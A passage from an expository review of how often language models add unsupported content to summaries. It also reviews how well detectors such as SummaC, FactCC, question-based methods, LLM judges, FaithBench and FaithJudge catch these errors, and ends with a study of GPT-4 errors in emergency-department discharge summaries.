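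Even this difference of 0.05 may not be real. Kimi K3 scored true facts 0.35 points higher than human annotators but false ones only 0.16 points higher, and this bias is larger than the 0.05 difference. With a second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the difference was 0.18, which would have looked like a clear effect on its own.

The test is also easier than it seems, because a model that never learned the true fact has no knowledge that conflicts with the source text. The best of the nine models correctly classified facts as true, false or fictional in only 54% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing. But the two largest models were almost as faithful to facts they classified as false (4.92) as to those they classified as true (4.94).

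Models did sometimes override the input. For example, when the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620. In a summary, a silent correction like this would hide the source's mistake from the reader.

Models have more trouble when they must draw conclusions from a text that conflicts with what they learned in training. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested models on problems that combined a new premise with facts learned in training. The models often failed to use the premise and relied only on those facts. Further training did not reliably fix this and often damaged the models' existing knowledge. This suggests that errors in a summary are most likely where it interprets the source, which is also where Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues found the subtle errors of recent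 models.

### Errors near the end of long summaries

Some parts of a summary contain more errors than others. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize Wikipedia texts of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Short summaries had 100 to 200 words, and long ones had up to 30% of the source's length. A language model split each summary sentence into small claims. An entailment model then scored each claim against every source sentence from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept the highest score for each claim. They divided each summary into five equal parts and averaged the scores in each part.

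The table shows long summaries by two of the models. The last column gives the drop, in hundredths, from the average of the first four parts to the fifth.

| Model and source length | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1,000 tokens | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8,000 tokens | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 10.8 |
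| Mistral 7B, 1,000 tokens | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B, 8,000 tokens | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 5.5 |

Llama, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini generally scored lowest near the end of their summaries, even short ones, and the decline was steeper in long ones. Mistral was the exception, since the last part of its long summaries scored at least as well as the rest at six of the eight source lengths. Llama's scores also declined toward the end of summaries of scientific papers, medical articles and government reports.

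These scores are not error rates, so 0.61 does not mean that 39% of the claims were unsupported. The method compares a claim with one source sentence at a time and may underrate a claim that draws on several. Closing sentences often draw on several, which could account for part of the drop. Yang and colleagues checked whether human summaries show the same pattern. On CNN/DailyMail, scores for the human-written references dipped in the middle and recovered, while scores for Llama's summaries ended below 0.6. But those references are lists of news highlights, which rarely have a concluding sentence.

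Yang and colleagues suggest that models may add unsupported content because they attend more and more to their own output as the summary grows. Llama gave the last sentence of its summaries nearly four times as much attention as the first or middle one, whereas Mistral attended to all three about equally. This fits the difference between the two models, but comparing two models cannot establish a cause.

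They also tested four remedies on Llama's summaries of 7,000-token texts. "Chunk and merge" summarizes the source in pieces and combines the results. MInference makes the model attend to only part of a long text, mainly to increase speed. LongWriter is a version of Llama with extra training on long outputs. AdaCAD adjusts word probabilities to give the source more influence.

| Method | Average over the whole summary | Last part | Drop |
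|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 0.72 | 0.64 | 10.3 |
| Chunk and merge | 0.77 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| MInference | 0.75 | 0.69 | 7.0 |
| LongWriter | 0.75 | 0.70 | 6.5 |
| AdaCAD | 0.77 | 0.64 | 15.8 |

Only chunk-and-merge clearly reduced the drop. In another part of the study, Llama on its own had a drop of 7.5 at this source length, so the results for MInference and LongWriter could be ordinary variation. AdaCAD raised the overall average as much as chunk-and-merge did, but did not change the ending.

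Summarizing a document in chunks and merging the results needs several runs of the model, and each chunk loses the context around it. In an example from *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, a guide to cutting vegetables recommends 2 to 3 inches for cooking and allows longer pieces for eating raw. A similar method produced a summary that gave 2 to 3 inches for everything. Asking for a shorter summary is simpler but will leave more out.

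### Reasoning before the summary

Reasoning models have mixed error rates, and it is unclear why reasoning would ever make a summary less faithful. One plausible explanation is that the model's guesses become part of the text it works from. While reasoning about the asthma trial, a model might note that the two people who withdrew had probably taken the drug. If the summary omits "probably", it presents this guess as a finding of the trial.

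*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) tests small reasoning models on questions about a given passage and finds more unsupported content in their reasoning than in their answers. The models sometimes reached correct answers through unsupported steps, so rewarding only the final answer would reinforce those steps. The paper proposes rewarding each step for staying faithful to the passage.

Other evidence comes from questions that models answer from memory. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compares Qwen3 models with and without reasoning and finds that reasoning corrected some wrong answers but also changed some right answers to wrong ones. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) attributes much of the effect of longer reasoning to whether the model attempts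 an answer. Some models made fewer errors because they declined more questions, while others made more because they attempted more. Similarly, a summarizer can include a doubtful detail or leave it out.

Tests conflict on whether more reasoning makes summaries more faithful. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, GPT-5's faithfulness declined on two automatic measures as its reasoning setting rose from minimal to high. Vectara's old leaderboard showed the opposite for GPT-5. The choice of measure may explain part of the conflict. When Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized scientific papers, the most reasoning gave the worst score on one measure, AlignScore, and the best on the other, SummaC. AlignScore was 0.88 without reasoning, 0.98 with a little and 0.75 with more, while SummaC was 0.48, 0.48 and 0.53. Each test used only 100 documents.

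GPT-5 was nevertheless the most faithful system in that study, and human raters agreed. However, reasoning models also copied relatively heavily, which may explain part of their lead.

### Stricter prompts, checking and rewriting

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to stick to the source, but this has worked poorly. It did not stop GPT-5 from adding outside knowledge, and a general request for accuracy mostly backfired in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. When Kochelka and colleagues told their models to treat every input as authoritative and not to correct it, the average score changed by about 0.01, and nearly half of the outputs did not change.

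A model can also criticize and revise its own draft, which takes several extra runs. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, this brought GPT-4.1's summaries closer to the references but left them less faithful than summaries from a plain request. When a model checks its draft, it may well miss the same errors it missed while writing.

Some systems therefore give the checking to other models. Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, describe one that works in four steps:

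1. A language model extracts up to ten claims from the summary.
2. The system collects evidence on each claim from the article, Wikipedia and the web.
3. Two other models rate how strongly the evidence contradicts the claim, from 0 to 1.
4. If the average is above 0.5, the first model rewrites the claim with as few changes as possible. The process can run up to three times.

Xie and Ni tested the system on 100 news summaries, 43 of them faithful and 57 with a small planted error. The average factuality score rose from 81 to 82 out of 100. It rose from 67 to 69 for the summaries with an error and stayed at 99 for the faithful ones. The system took about 60 seconds per summary and left most of the planted errors in place. When a Llama model did the extraction and rewriting, the system changed nothing.

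Three human raters saw a larger benefit, rating the factual reliability of 50 of the summaries at 3.72 out of 5 before correction and 4.08 after. This is hard to reconcile with so few edits, because an average gain of 0.36 would require nearly one summary in five to improve by two points.

The system looks for contradictions, so it also misses invented details that no evidence contradicts. Wikipedia may even support a detail that the article lacks, so the system checks truth more than faithfulness to the article.

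### A verbatim quote for every claim

A model can also attach an exact quote from the source to each claim. A simple program can confirm that the quote is genuine, and the reader can compare it with the claim without opening the source.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested how well this works in medicine. They used GPT-4o-mini to write 222 questions based on four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Fourteen models answered in short prose from the same guideline sections, with instructions to support every claim with a verbatim quote. The task was question answering, but like faithful summarization, it required every claim to come from the supplied text.

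A language model judged whether the quotes alone supported every point of a claim. Its judgments closely matched those of two human annotators on 70 cases (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81). A second check searched the guideline sections for details that the quotes left out. The table gives percentages of all claims for eight of the models.

| Model | With a verbatim quote | Fully supported by the quote | Fully supported after the search |
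|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Most models could quote accurately, but their quotes often covered only part of the claim. Every quote from Claude Opus 5 was genuine, yet the quotes fully supported little more than a third of its claims. In one answer, it advised taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quote gave the dose and the purpose but not the week. Claude's sentences were often longer than GPT-5.4's and so needed more support, but Claude also did worse than GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length.

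A claim that goes beyond its quote may still be supported elsewhere in the source guideline. For Claude Opus 5, the search found the missing support for 316 of 658 claims, so the most common problem was a quote that was too short. Of the 98 claims that still lacked full support, 54 overstated a finding, for example by making a recommendation sound stronger than it was. Another 31 contained details that the search did not find, and 13 had no verbatim quote. About 5% of the model's claims therefore added something apparently absent from the guideline, and 8% overstated what was there. A reader who sees only the quotes cannot tell these claims from the hundreds whose quotes were merely too short, and would have to check them all against the guideline.

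A stricter prompt required the quotes to support every point of a claim, which improved results for most models. Many claims with a genuine quote still lacked full support.

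## How well software detects unsupported content

An organization that produces thousands of summaries a day cannot have people compare each one with its source, even if every claim comes with a quote. A detector automates the comparison: it takes a source and a summary and returns a score or a verdict. Researchers have built detectors in several ways, and one false summary of the asthma trial is enough to show how each works and where it fails. The source is:

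> The trial enrolled 120 adults with mild asthma. Those given the drug had fewer attacks over 12 weeks. Two withdrew because of headaches.

The false summary is "Adults with severe asthma had fewer attacks over 12 weeks on the drug."

### Why word overlap fails

ROUGE-1 gives this summary 0.92 out of 1. It counts "severe" as one miss among 13 words, however much the word changes the meaning, and it does not use the source. BERTScore, a later measure, compares words by numerical representations of their meaning in context. This lets "medicine" match "drug", but "severe" and "mild" also tend to have similar representations because they occur in similar sentences.

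Maynez and colleagues used the human labels on their XSum summaries to test how well such scores track faithfulness. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when a score ranks the summaries exactly as the annotators do and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated.

| Score | Correlation with being faithful | Correlation with being factual |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.431 | 0.264 |
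| ROUGE-1 | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.162 | 0.113 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.162 | 0.095 |
| Questions and answers | 0.044 | 0.027 |

The entailment score, which estimates whether the article entails the summary, had a correlation of 0.431, more than twice that of ROUGE-1. That is still only moderate, and a detector at that level will often rank an unfaithful summary above a faithful one.

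Word overlap is a poor measure of faithfulness even when the summary is compared with the source instead of the reference. *FEQA* tested this on sentences that were not straight copies. ROUGE-1's rank correlation with faithfulness was 0.16 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.00 on XSum, where summaries use mostly new wording.

### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier takes two texts and estimates the separate probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Developers train it on large collections of sentence pairs that people have labelled. For the asthma trial, the source is the first text and the summary is the second, and a good classifier should give contradiction a high probability.

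Early attempts barely beat guessing. Kryściński and colleagues trained a classifier on a standard collection of pairs and tested it on 503 summary sentences that they had labelled themselves. Its balanced accuracy was 51.5%. This measure averages two shares:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (flawed summaries flagged / all flawed + sound summaries passed / all sound)

Random guessing scores 50% on this measure. Plain accuracy would be misleading because many test sets are unbalanced. In SummEval, for example, about 91% of the summaries are factually consistent, so a program that labeled every summary consistent would be about 91% accurate without detecting any errors.

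The standard pairs contain few of the mistakes that summarizers make, so Kryściński and colleagues generated a million training examples from CNN/DailyMail articles. They took a sentence from an article and either paraphrased it, by translating it into another language and back, or introduced an error, by swapping a name, number or pronoun for another or by adding or removing a "not". The detector they trained on these examples, FactCC, takes the whole article and one summary sentence as input. It scored 74.2% on the same test.

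FactCC is limited by its training on a short list of artificial errors. None of these errors swaps one adjective for another, so the training data has no examples like "severe" in place of "mild". Kryściński and colleagues found that it mostly missed violations of common sense, which are easy for people to spot but hard to generate with rules. FactCC also checks one summary sentence at a time, so it cannot detect a pronoun that refers to the wrong person in an earlier sentence.

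*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) uses ordinary entailment classifiers but applies them to pairs of sentences rather than to the whole document and summary. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier gave a probability of 0.91 that a document entailed a three-sentence summary, although the last sentence was unsupported. SummaC pairs every source sentence with every summary sentence and keeps the highest entailment score for each summary sentence. In the example, these scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, the lowest being for the unsupported sentence. The simple version averages them, giving 0.67. A trained version uses the full distribution of scores for each summary sentence, because a single high score may be a fluke.

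A single source sentence is sometimes too small a unit to check a summary against. The next table uses invented figures to show how SummaC might score two versions of the asthma summary.

| Source sentence | "Adults with severe asthma had fewer attacks…" | "Adults with mild asthma had fewer attacks…" |
|---|---|---|
| "The trial enrolled 120 adults with mild asthma." | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| "Those given the drug had fewer attacks over 12 weeks." | 0.45 | 0.50 |
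| "Two withdrew because of headaches." | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The true summary scores hardly better than the false one because no single source sentence includes both who took part and what happened to them. Comparing the summary with pairs of neighbouring source sentences would help in this case, but on real test sets it raised the balanced accuracy of SummaC's trained version only from 74.4% to 74.7%.

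The benefit of splitting texts into sentences also depends on the classifier's training data. With one training collection, splitting raised the simple version's score from 56.4% to 70.3%. After Laban and colleagues added a second collection, from fact-checking, the score was 72.1% with or without splitting.

### Questions and answers

Another family of detectors turns the summary into a quiz. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced QAGS, and *FEQA* appeared at about the same time. Both follow the three steps that *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) sets out:

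1. One model picks names and key phrases in the summary and writes a question for each.
2. A second model answers the questions from the source.
3. The program compares the two sets of answers.

FEQA compares them by shared words, with the same F1 formula as ROUGE. For the false asthma summary, the quiz might look like this:

| Question | Answer in the summary | Answer from the source | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
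| What condition did the adults have? | severe asthma | mild asthma | 0.5 |
| What did the adults have fewer of? | attacks | attacks | 1 |
| For how long? | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 1 |
| What were they taking? | drug | drug | 1 |

The question about the condition reveals the error, and a reader can see immediately which words are wrong. But "severe asthma" still gets half credit for the word "asthma", and the average score is high, at 0.88. An accurate summary with the answers "mild asthma", "attacks" and "medicine" would score only 0.67, because "medicine" and "drug" have no word in common.

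The two models also make mistakes. In a manual check of 100 questions, *FEQA* found that about 94% were well formed, but the answering model handled only 78% correctly. It often failed to detect that the source had no answer or to find one that was there, and it did worse on long articles.

Maynez and colleagues found almost no correlation between their question-based score and faithfulness (0.044). Their examples show how a false summary can pass. One system generated a summary in which a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The question was what type of mine had collapsed, and "coal" was the right answer. In another case, the question contained invented material, and the model still found the expected answer in the article.

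*FEQA* reports the reverse ranking, with rank correlations of 0.28 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.21 on XSum for the question-based method, and about zero for entailment. Differences between the entailment models probably explain much of the conflict. *FEQA* used an older design, while Maynez and colleagues used a model pretrained on general text. Laban and colleagues later confirmed that older entailment models do badly at this task.

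Laban and colleagues then tested both families of detectors on six sets of labelled news summaries, including FRANK and the set from Maynez and colleagues. QuestEval is a later question-based detector that also generates questions from the source, and DAE checks the grammatical links between words.

| Detector | Average balanced accuracy | Worst and best dataset | Documents per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
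| SummaC, trained version | 74.4% | 62.7%, 89.5% | 433 |
| QuestEval | 69.4% | 62.1%, 82.1% | 23 |
| DAE | 64.2% | 50.8%, 75.9% | 755 |
| FactCC | 62.8% | 57.6%, 75.9% | 13,900 |
| Entailment on the whole document | 61.3% | 57.5%, 66.6% | 6,200 |
| FEQA | 58.7% | 53.6%, 69.9% | 34 |

No detector did well on every dataset. FactCC got its 75.9% on the test set that came with it and fell to about 60% on most others. The figures are also somewhat inflated, because Laban and colleagues set each detector's cutoff separately for each dataset using labelled examples, which someone with a new kind of document would not have.

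### Checking claim by claim

Newer detectors often split the summary into single claims, so that one error cannot hide among correct statements. HallDetect, from Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, combines this with an entailment classifier. A small language model first extracts the claims. The program then cuts the source into pieces at five sizes, from the whole text down to sixteenths, and the classifier compares every claim with every piece. Each claim gets a score:

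claim score = highest entailment probability − highest contradiction probability

For the asthma summary, one claim would be that the adults had severe asthma. If the best entailment figure is 0.02 and the strongest contradiction 0.95, the claim scores −0.93. For n claims with positive scores, the summary's score is:

summary score = 1 − (claim score 1 × … × claim score n)^(1/n)

A summary counts as containing unsupported content if its score is above 0.5. A single claim that scores zero or below sets the summary's score to 1, so the word "severe" would be enough to flag the whole summary.

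This rule catches nearly all flawed summaries but raises many false alarms. On QAGS-C, a set of CNN/DailyMail summaries, HallDetect found 96% to 100% of the flawed ones, depending on which language model extracted the claims. Only 58% to 64% of the summaries it flagged were flawed, compared with about half of the whole set. Pronouns cause many of the false alarms. "They had fewer attacks" may look contradicted once the program has separated it from the sentence that explains who "they" are.

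Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also hide an error. In "After two adults withdrew because of headaches, those given the drug had fewer attacks", the claims about the withdrawals and the attacks are each correct, but the order of events is invented. A detector that checks only those two claims will pass the sentence.

Splitting a summary into separate claims helps some detectors but not others. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested detectors on four datasets with both whole summaries and separate claims. Vectara's small detector HHEM improved slightly with splitting, from an average of 65.8% to 67.1%. GPT-4o did better on whole summaries, scoring 77.4% with its best prompt, compared with 73.0% on claims.

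HallDetect dates from August 2026, but Oukelmoun and colleagues chose small, compressed models from 2024 that run on a home computer. They did not compare it with SummaC or other specialized detectors, so how it performs relative to them is unknown.

### Language models as judges

The simplest method is to give a general language model the source and the summary and instruct it to look for unsupported content. The model needs no special training, can consider the whole text at once and can explain its judgment. A current model would very probably catch the unsupported word "severe" in a summary of a three-sentence source.

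Judges have more trouble with additions that are true. Suppose the summary reads "Adults with mild asthma, a disease of the airways, had fewer attacks on the drug." The source does not define asthma, but the model's training data did, so the addition may look supported. Qi and colleagues tested this on 1,336 news summaries, divided almost equally among those with no added description, a true one or a false one. For a summary that mentioned Belfast, the true description was "a city of the United Kingdom" and the false one was "a city in America". The judge had to decide which group each summary belonged to.

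GPT-4o had an average F1 score of 0.46 across the three groups, compared with 0.32 for random answers. Giving it examples or asking it to think step by step made almost no difference. Letting it look up evidence in the article and then in a knowledge base raised the score to 0.50. The inserted phrases are clumsier than real additions, and the test is harder than simply judging whether content is supported. The weakness still matters in practice, because a model that relies on its own knowledge to judge summaries will tend to accept the additions that a reader cannot trace to the source.

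### FaithBench: a test of difficult cases

By 2024, most test sets contained summaries from models that few people still used. FaithBench, by Bao and colleagues, contains summaries from ten newer models in eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. For most families, they chose the smallest model of the latest generation because such models are widely used.

Bao and colleagues wanted only difficult cases. Five detectors, including HHEM and two GPT models acting as judges, first rated the summaries on Vectara's leaderboard. The researchers kept the 115 passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. They then removed passages with stray captions or advertisements, and some about European sports that used terms the annotators did not know, which left 75 passages and 750 summaries.

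Eleven people labelled the summaries, about half graduate students and half machine learning engineers. Two or three worked on each summary, using a tool that highlighted similar sentences in the source. They marked every suspect phrase, labelled it and wrote the reason. For the test of detectors, a summary counted as flawed if its worst label was "unwanted" or "questionable", and as sound if that label was "benign" or better.

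| Detector | Type | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS with GPT-4o | Claims, checked by a language model | 62.3% |
| o1-mini | Language model | 61.2% |
| TruLens | Parts of the summary, checked by a language model | 61.1% |
| o3-mini | Language model | 58.9% |
| GPT-4o | Language model | 56.2% |
| HHEM-2.1 | Trained classifier | 55.3% |
| MiniCheck, best version | Trained classifier | 55.2% |
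| AlignScore, large version | Trained classifier | 52.0% |
| True-NLI | Entailment classifier | 51.0% |

Most detectors performed close to chance. The reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini beat GPT-4o, but a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning made all the OpenAI models worse. For nine of the 13 detectors, more than 70% of mistakes were failures to flag unwanted content.

These figures do not describe ordinary summaries. When five detectors disagree about a summary, at least one must be wrong, so the low scores for those five are partly a result of how the summaries were chosen. The passages are also short, mostly between 106 and 380 words. Tamber and colleagues compare results on FaithBench with results on three less selective datasets. AggreFact has news summaries by older models, RAGTruth has output from six models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, and the *TofuEval* column covers that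 dataset's council meetings. The table gives balanced accuracy for whole summaries and leaves out FaithBench's benign and questionable cases.

| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth | *TofuEval* | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| MiniCheck, 7-billion version | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini, high setting | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

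On less selective material, a good detector of that generation was correct about 80% of the time. MiniCheck, which was trained on errors that GPT-4 generated for that purpose, performed nearly as well as much larger models.

### FaithJudge and its rates

In FaithJudge, also by Tamber and colleagues, the prompt for checking a summary includes other summaries of the same article in which people have already marked the errors. Each FaithBench passage has ten labelled summaries, so the researchers could show the judge nine and test it on the tenth.

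Given examples, o3-mini at its high setting judged summaries with a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. It flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted content (81%) and accepted 176 of the 203 faithful ones (87%). Without examples, the same model's balanced accuracy was 68.8% at best. The 84.0% figure excludes the benign and questionable summaries. In a test that counted those as flawed, accuracy was 77.6%.

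Different models often make errors on the same passage, so the labelled examples may reveal part of the answer to the judge. The method also needs labelled summaries of the same source text, so it can rank new models on a fixed set of articles, but a hospital could not use it on a new patient record that has no labelled summaries.

Tamber and colleagues used FaithJudge to rate models on summarizing FaithBench and RAGTruth articles, answering questions from a passage, and describing a business from structured data. Among the 12 models in their published table, the overall share of flawed responses ranged from 7.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 28.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. Vectara's old leaderboard gives much lower rates for the same models.

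| Model | FaithBench summaries | RAGTruth summaries | All four tasks | Vectara, old set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.2% | 6.7% | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o | 40.3% | 10.0% | 15.9% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.9% | 14.7% | 16.0% | 4.4% |

Much of the gap comes from how the test material was chosen. The FaithBench articles were chosen because they had caused disputes, and the RAGTruth selection includes only sources on which at least one earlier model had made an error. The overall rate also includes tasks other than summarization, and 30 of GPT-4o's 81 flawed responses were business descriptions.

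Detector errors account for some of the rest. HHEM flagged only 0.7% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's summaries, so it can't have raised many false alarms there. Any mistakes it made must have been mostly missed errors, so the true error rate was probably higher. FaithJudge wrongly flagged 13% of the faithful summaries in FaithBench, so it can also overstate the error rate of a very good model.

Changing only the judge changes the figures. Out of 511 responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini flagged 52, Llama 4 Maverick flagged 71, and Gemini 2.0 Flash itself flagged 31. Rankings depend less on the judge than rates do, since all three judges put Gemini first or second among the three models. Across the ten FaithBench models, FaithJudge ordered 6 of the 45 pairs differently from the human labels, compared with 16 for Vectara's leaderboard.

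### Errors in the human labels

All these accuracies depend on the human labels being right. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, tested this on two older datasets, QAGS-C and SummEval. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked every summary, quoted any unsupported phrase and gave a reason. Where either model disagreed with the original label, two people reviewed the case.

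In QAGS-C, this happened for 41 of 235 summaries, and the reviewers' decisions imply that 22 of those labels were wrong. Most of the corrections changed a label from sound to flawed, so the original annotators had mainly overlooked errors. Both models disagreed with the label in 21 cases, and the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of them. The next table shows how the corrections affect accuracy, measured here as the plain share of correct verdicts.

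| QAGS-C | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 86.0% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 96.2% |

If 22 of 235 labels are wrong, a perfect detector would score only about 91% on the original set, and score differences near that level would be weak evidence of which detector is better. The two models were nearly tied on the original labels but six points apart on the new ones.

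In SummEval, the reviewers examined 100 of 242 disputed labels and overturned 78. The estimated accuracy of both models rose to about 91%.

The corrected figures probably overstate the models' accuracy. The reviewers were two of the researchers, and seeing the models' reasons before deciding may have swayed them. If they could not agree, the case was settled by a majority vote that included the two models. Nobody rechecked the labels that both models had accepted, so if a label was wrong and both models agreed with it, their verdicts still count as correct. A fairer test would have people review a random sample of all the labels without seeing the models' findings.

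Even with that discount, recent detectors appear to perform several points better than old benchmarks indicate. Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 may well do better. But the summaries in both datasets come from older systems, whose errors are easier to spot than the errors in FaithBench.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector that is right 84% of the time can still be wrong about most of the summaries it flags. If 50 of 1,000 summaries are flawed, and the detector is equally accurate on flawed and sound ones, it will catch 42 of the flawed summaries and miss 8. It will also wrongly flag 152 of the 950 sound ones, or 16%. Of its 194 flags, 42 will be correct, or about 22%.

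False alarms outnumber correct detections because there are 19 times as many sound summaries as flawed ones. The table shows how the result changes with the detector's accuracy and the number of flawed summaries.

| Accuracy | Flawed per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 50 | 42 | 8 | 152 | 22% |
| 95% | 50 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
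| 84% | 500 | 420 | 80 | 80 | 84% |
| 95% | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 49.5 | 16% |

With 50 flawed summaries per 1,000, half of the flags are still false alarms at 95% accuracy. For nine in ten flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 5 of the 950 sound summaries. The share of false alarms rises as summarizers improve. With 10 flawed summaries per 1,000, as in the last row, about five in six of even the better detector's flags are false alarms.

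HallDetect had a similar problem on dialogue summaries from *TofuEval*, a minority of which were flawed. In its best result there, it caught 94% of the flawed summaries, but only 22% of its flags were correct.

Raising the cutoff for a flag reduces false alarms but misses more errors. Which of these is worse depends on how the flags are used. If the program automatically rewrites or deletes whatever it flags, it will change or remove 152 sound summaries in order to catch 42 flawed ones. If a person reviews the flags, the 84% detector is more useful, even though only 22% of the summaries it flags are flawed. The reviewer could find 42 of the 50 flawed summaries by reading 194 instead of 1,000, and about 1% of the unflagged summaries would still contain an error, down from 5% of the full set.

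## Errors in medical summaries and their consequences

An error that a detector misses in a medical summary does damage only if someone relies on it, such as a family doctor reading about a patient's hospital stay or a specialist meeting the patient for the first time. The risk is easier to judge when a study separates how often errors occur, how severe each would be if someone acted on it, and whether any has harmed a patient.

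As an invented example, suppose a hospital's software writes 1,000 summaries and 300 contain an error. In 10 of the 300, the error could cause serious injury. Doctors notice six of these errors in time, three turn out not to affect treatment, and one leads to a patient's injury. The error rate is 30%, the rate of potentially serious errors is 1%, and the injury rate is 0.1%. Most studies measure the first rate, some estimate the second, and hardly any could detect the third.

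### One hundred emergency visits

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 100 adult visits to a San Francisco emergency department. They prompted GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn the doctor's note on each visit, typically about 800 words long, into a discharge summary without adding anything that was not in the note. Two trainee emergency doctors checked every summary against the note, and a senior doctor settled any remaining disagreement.

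| Share of summaries | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Information absent from the note | 42% | 64% |
| Information that is wrong or contradicts the note | 10% | 36% |
| Relevant information omitted | 47% | 50% |
| No error of any kind | 33% | 10% |

The study uses the word "hallucination" only for the first row. Contradictions are also unsupported content, so between 42% and 52% of GPT-4 summaries had unsupported content, depending on how many had both faults.

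Of GPT-4's 48 additions, 15 filled gaps where the hospital had removed identifying details from the notes before the study. Another 24 concerned follow-up care, such as appointments or warning signs that should bring the patient back. This advice often suited the patient's condition, but it was not in the note. Without these two kinds of error, 47% of the summaries would have been error-free instead of 33%.

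One summary mentioned follow-up with rheumatology and neurology that was not in the note. A family doctor might assume that the hospital had arranged both appointments and not refer the patient.

### Why average harm was low

After the main analysis, a senior emergency doctor rated the potential harm of every GPT-4 error from 0 (none) to 7 (death). A score of 1 means distress or inconvenience, 2 extra treatment, 3 temporary harm and 4 permanent harm. The average score was 0.57. The last column of the table shows the number of errors multiplied by their average score.

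| Kind of error | Number | Average harm | Total harm points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or contradicts the note | 10 | 0.70 | 7 |
| Absent from the note | 48 | 0.42 | 20 |
| Omission | 64 | 0.67 | 43 |
| All errors | 122 | 0.57 | 70 |

Errors can be this common and do so little harm on average because even a trivial error makes a summary count as faulty. One of the omissions was a drug test result that the reviewer called "not extremely relevant". Dozens of errors like this bring the average harm closer to zero.

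Averages also obscure the worst cases. Three errors scored 4 or more, and together they account for 14 of the 70 harm points. The most serious, which scored 6, was a statement that the patient had vertigo "likely due to a stroke", when the diagnosis was migraine. The other two each scored 4 and were omissions. One summary did not mention that staff had raised a stroke alert, and another left out the measured pressure in a patient's eye. If the doctor had given the stroke error a 7, for death, the average would have risen by less than 0.01. An average on this scale also counts one death as equal to seven cases of mild anxiety, which is hard to defend.

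The stroke error was one of those in which the model filled a gap left by redaction. A hospital's own software would normally have access to the full note, so this error might not occur in practice. Redaction does not explain the two severe omissions.

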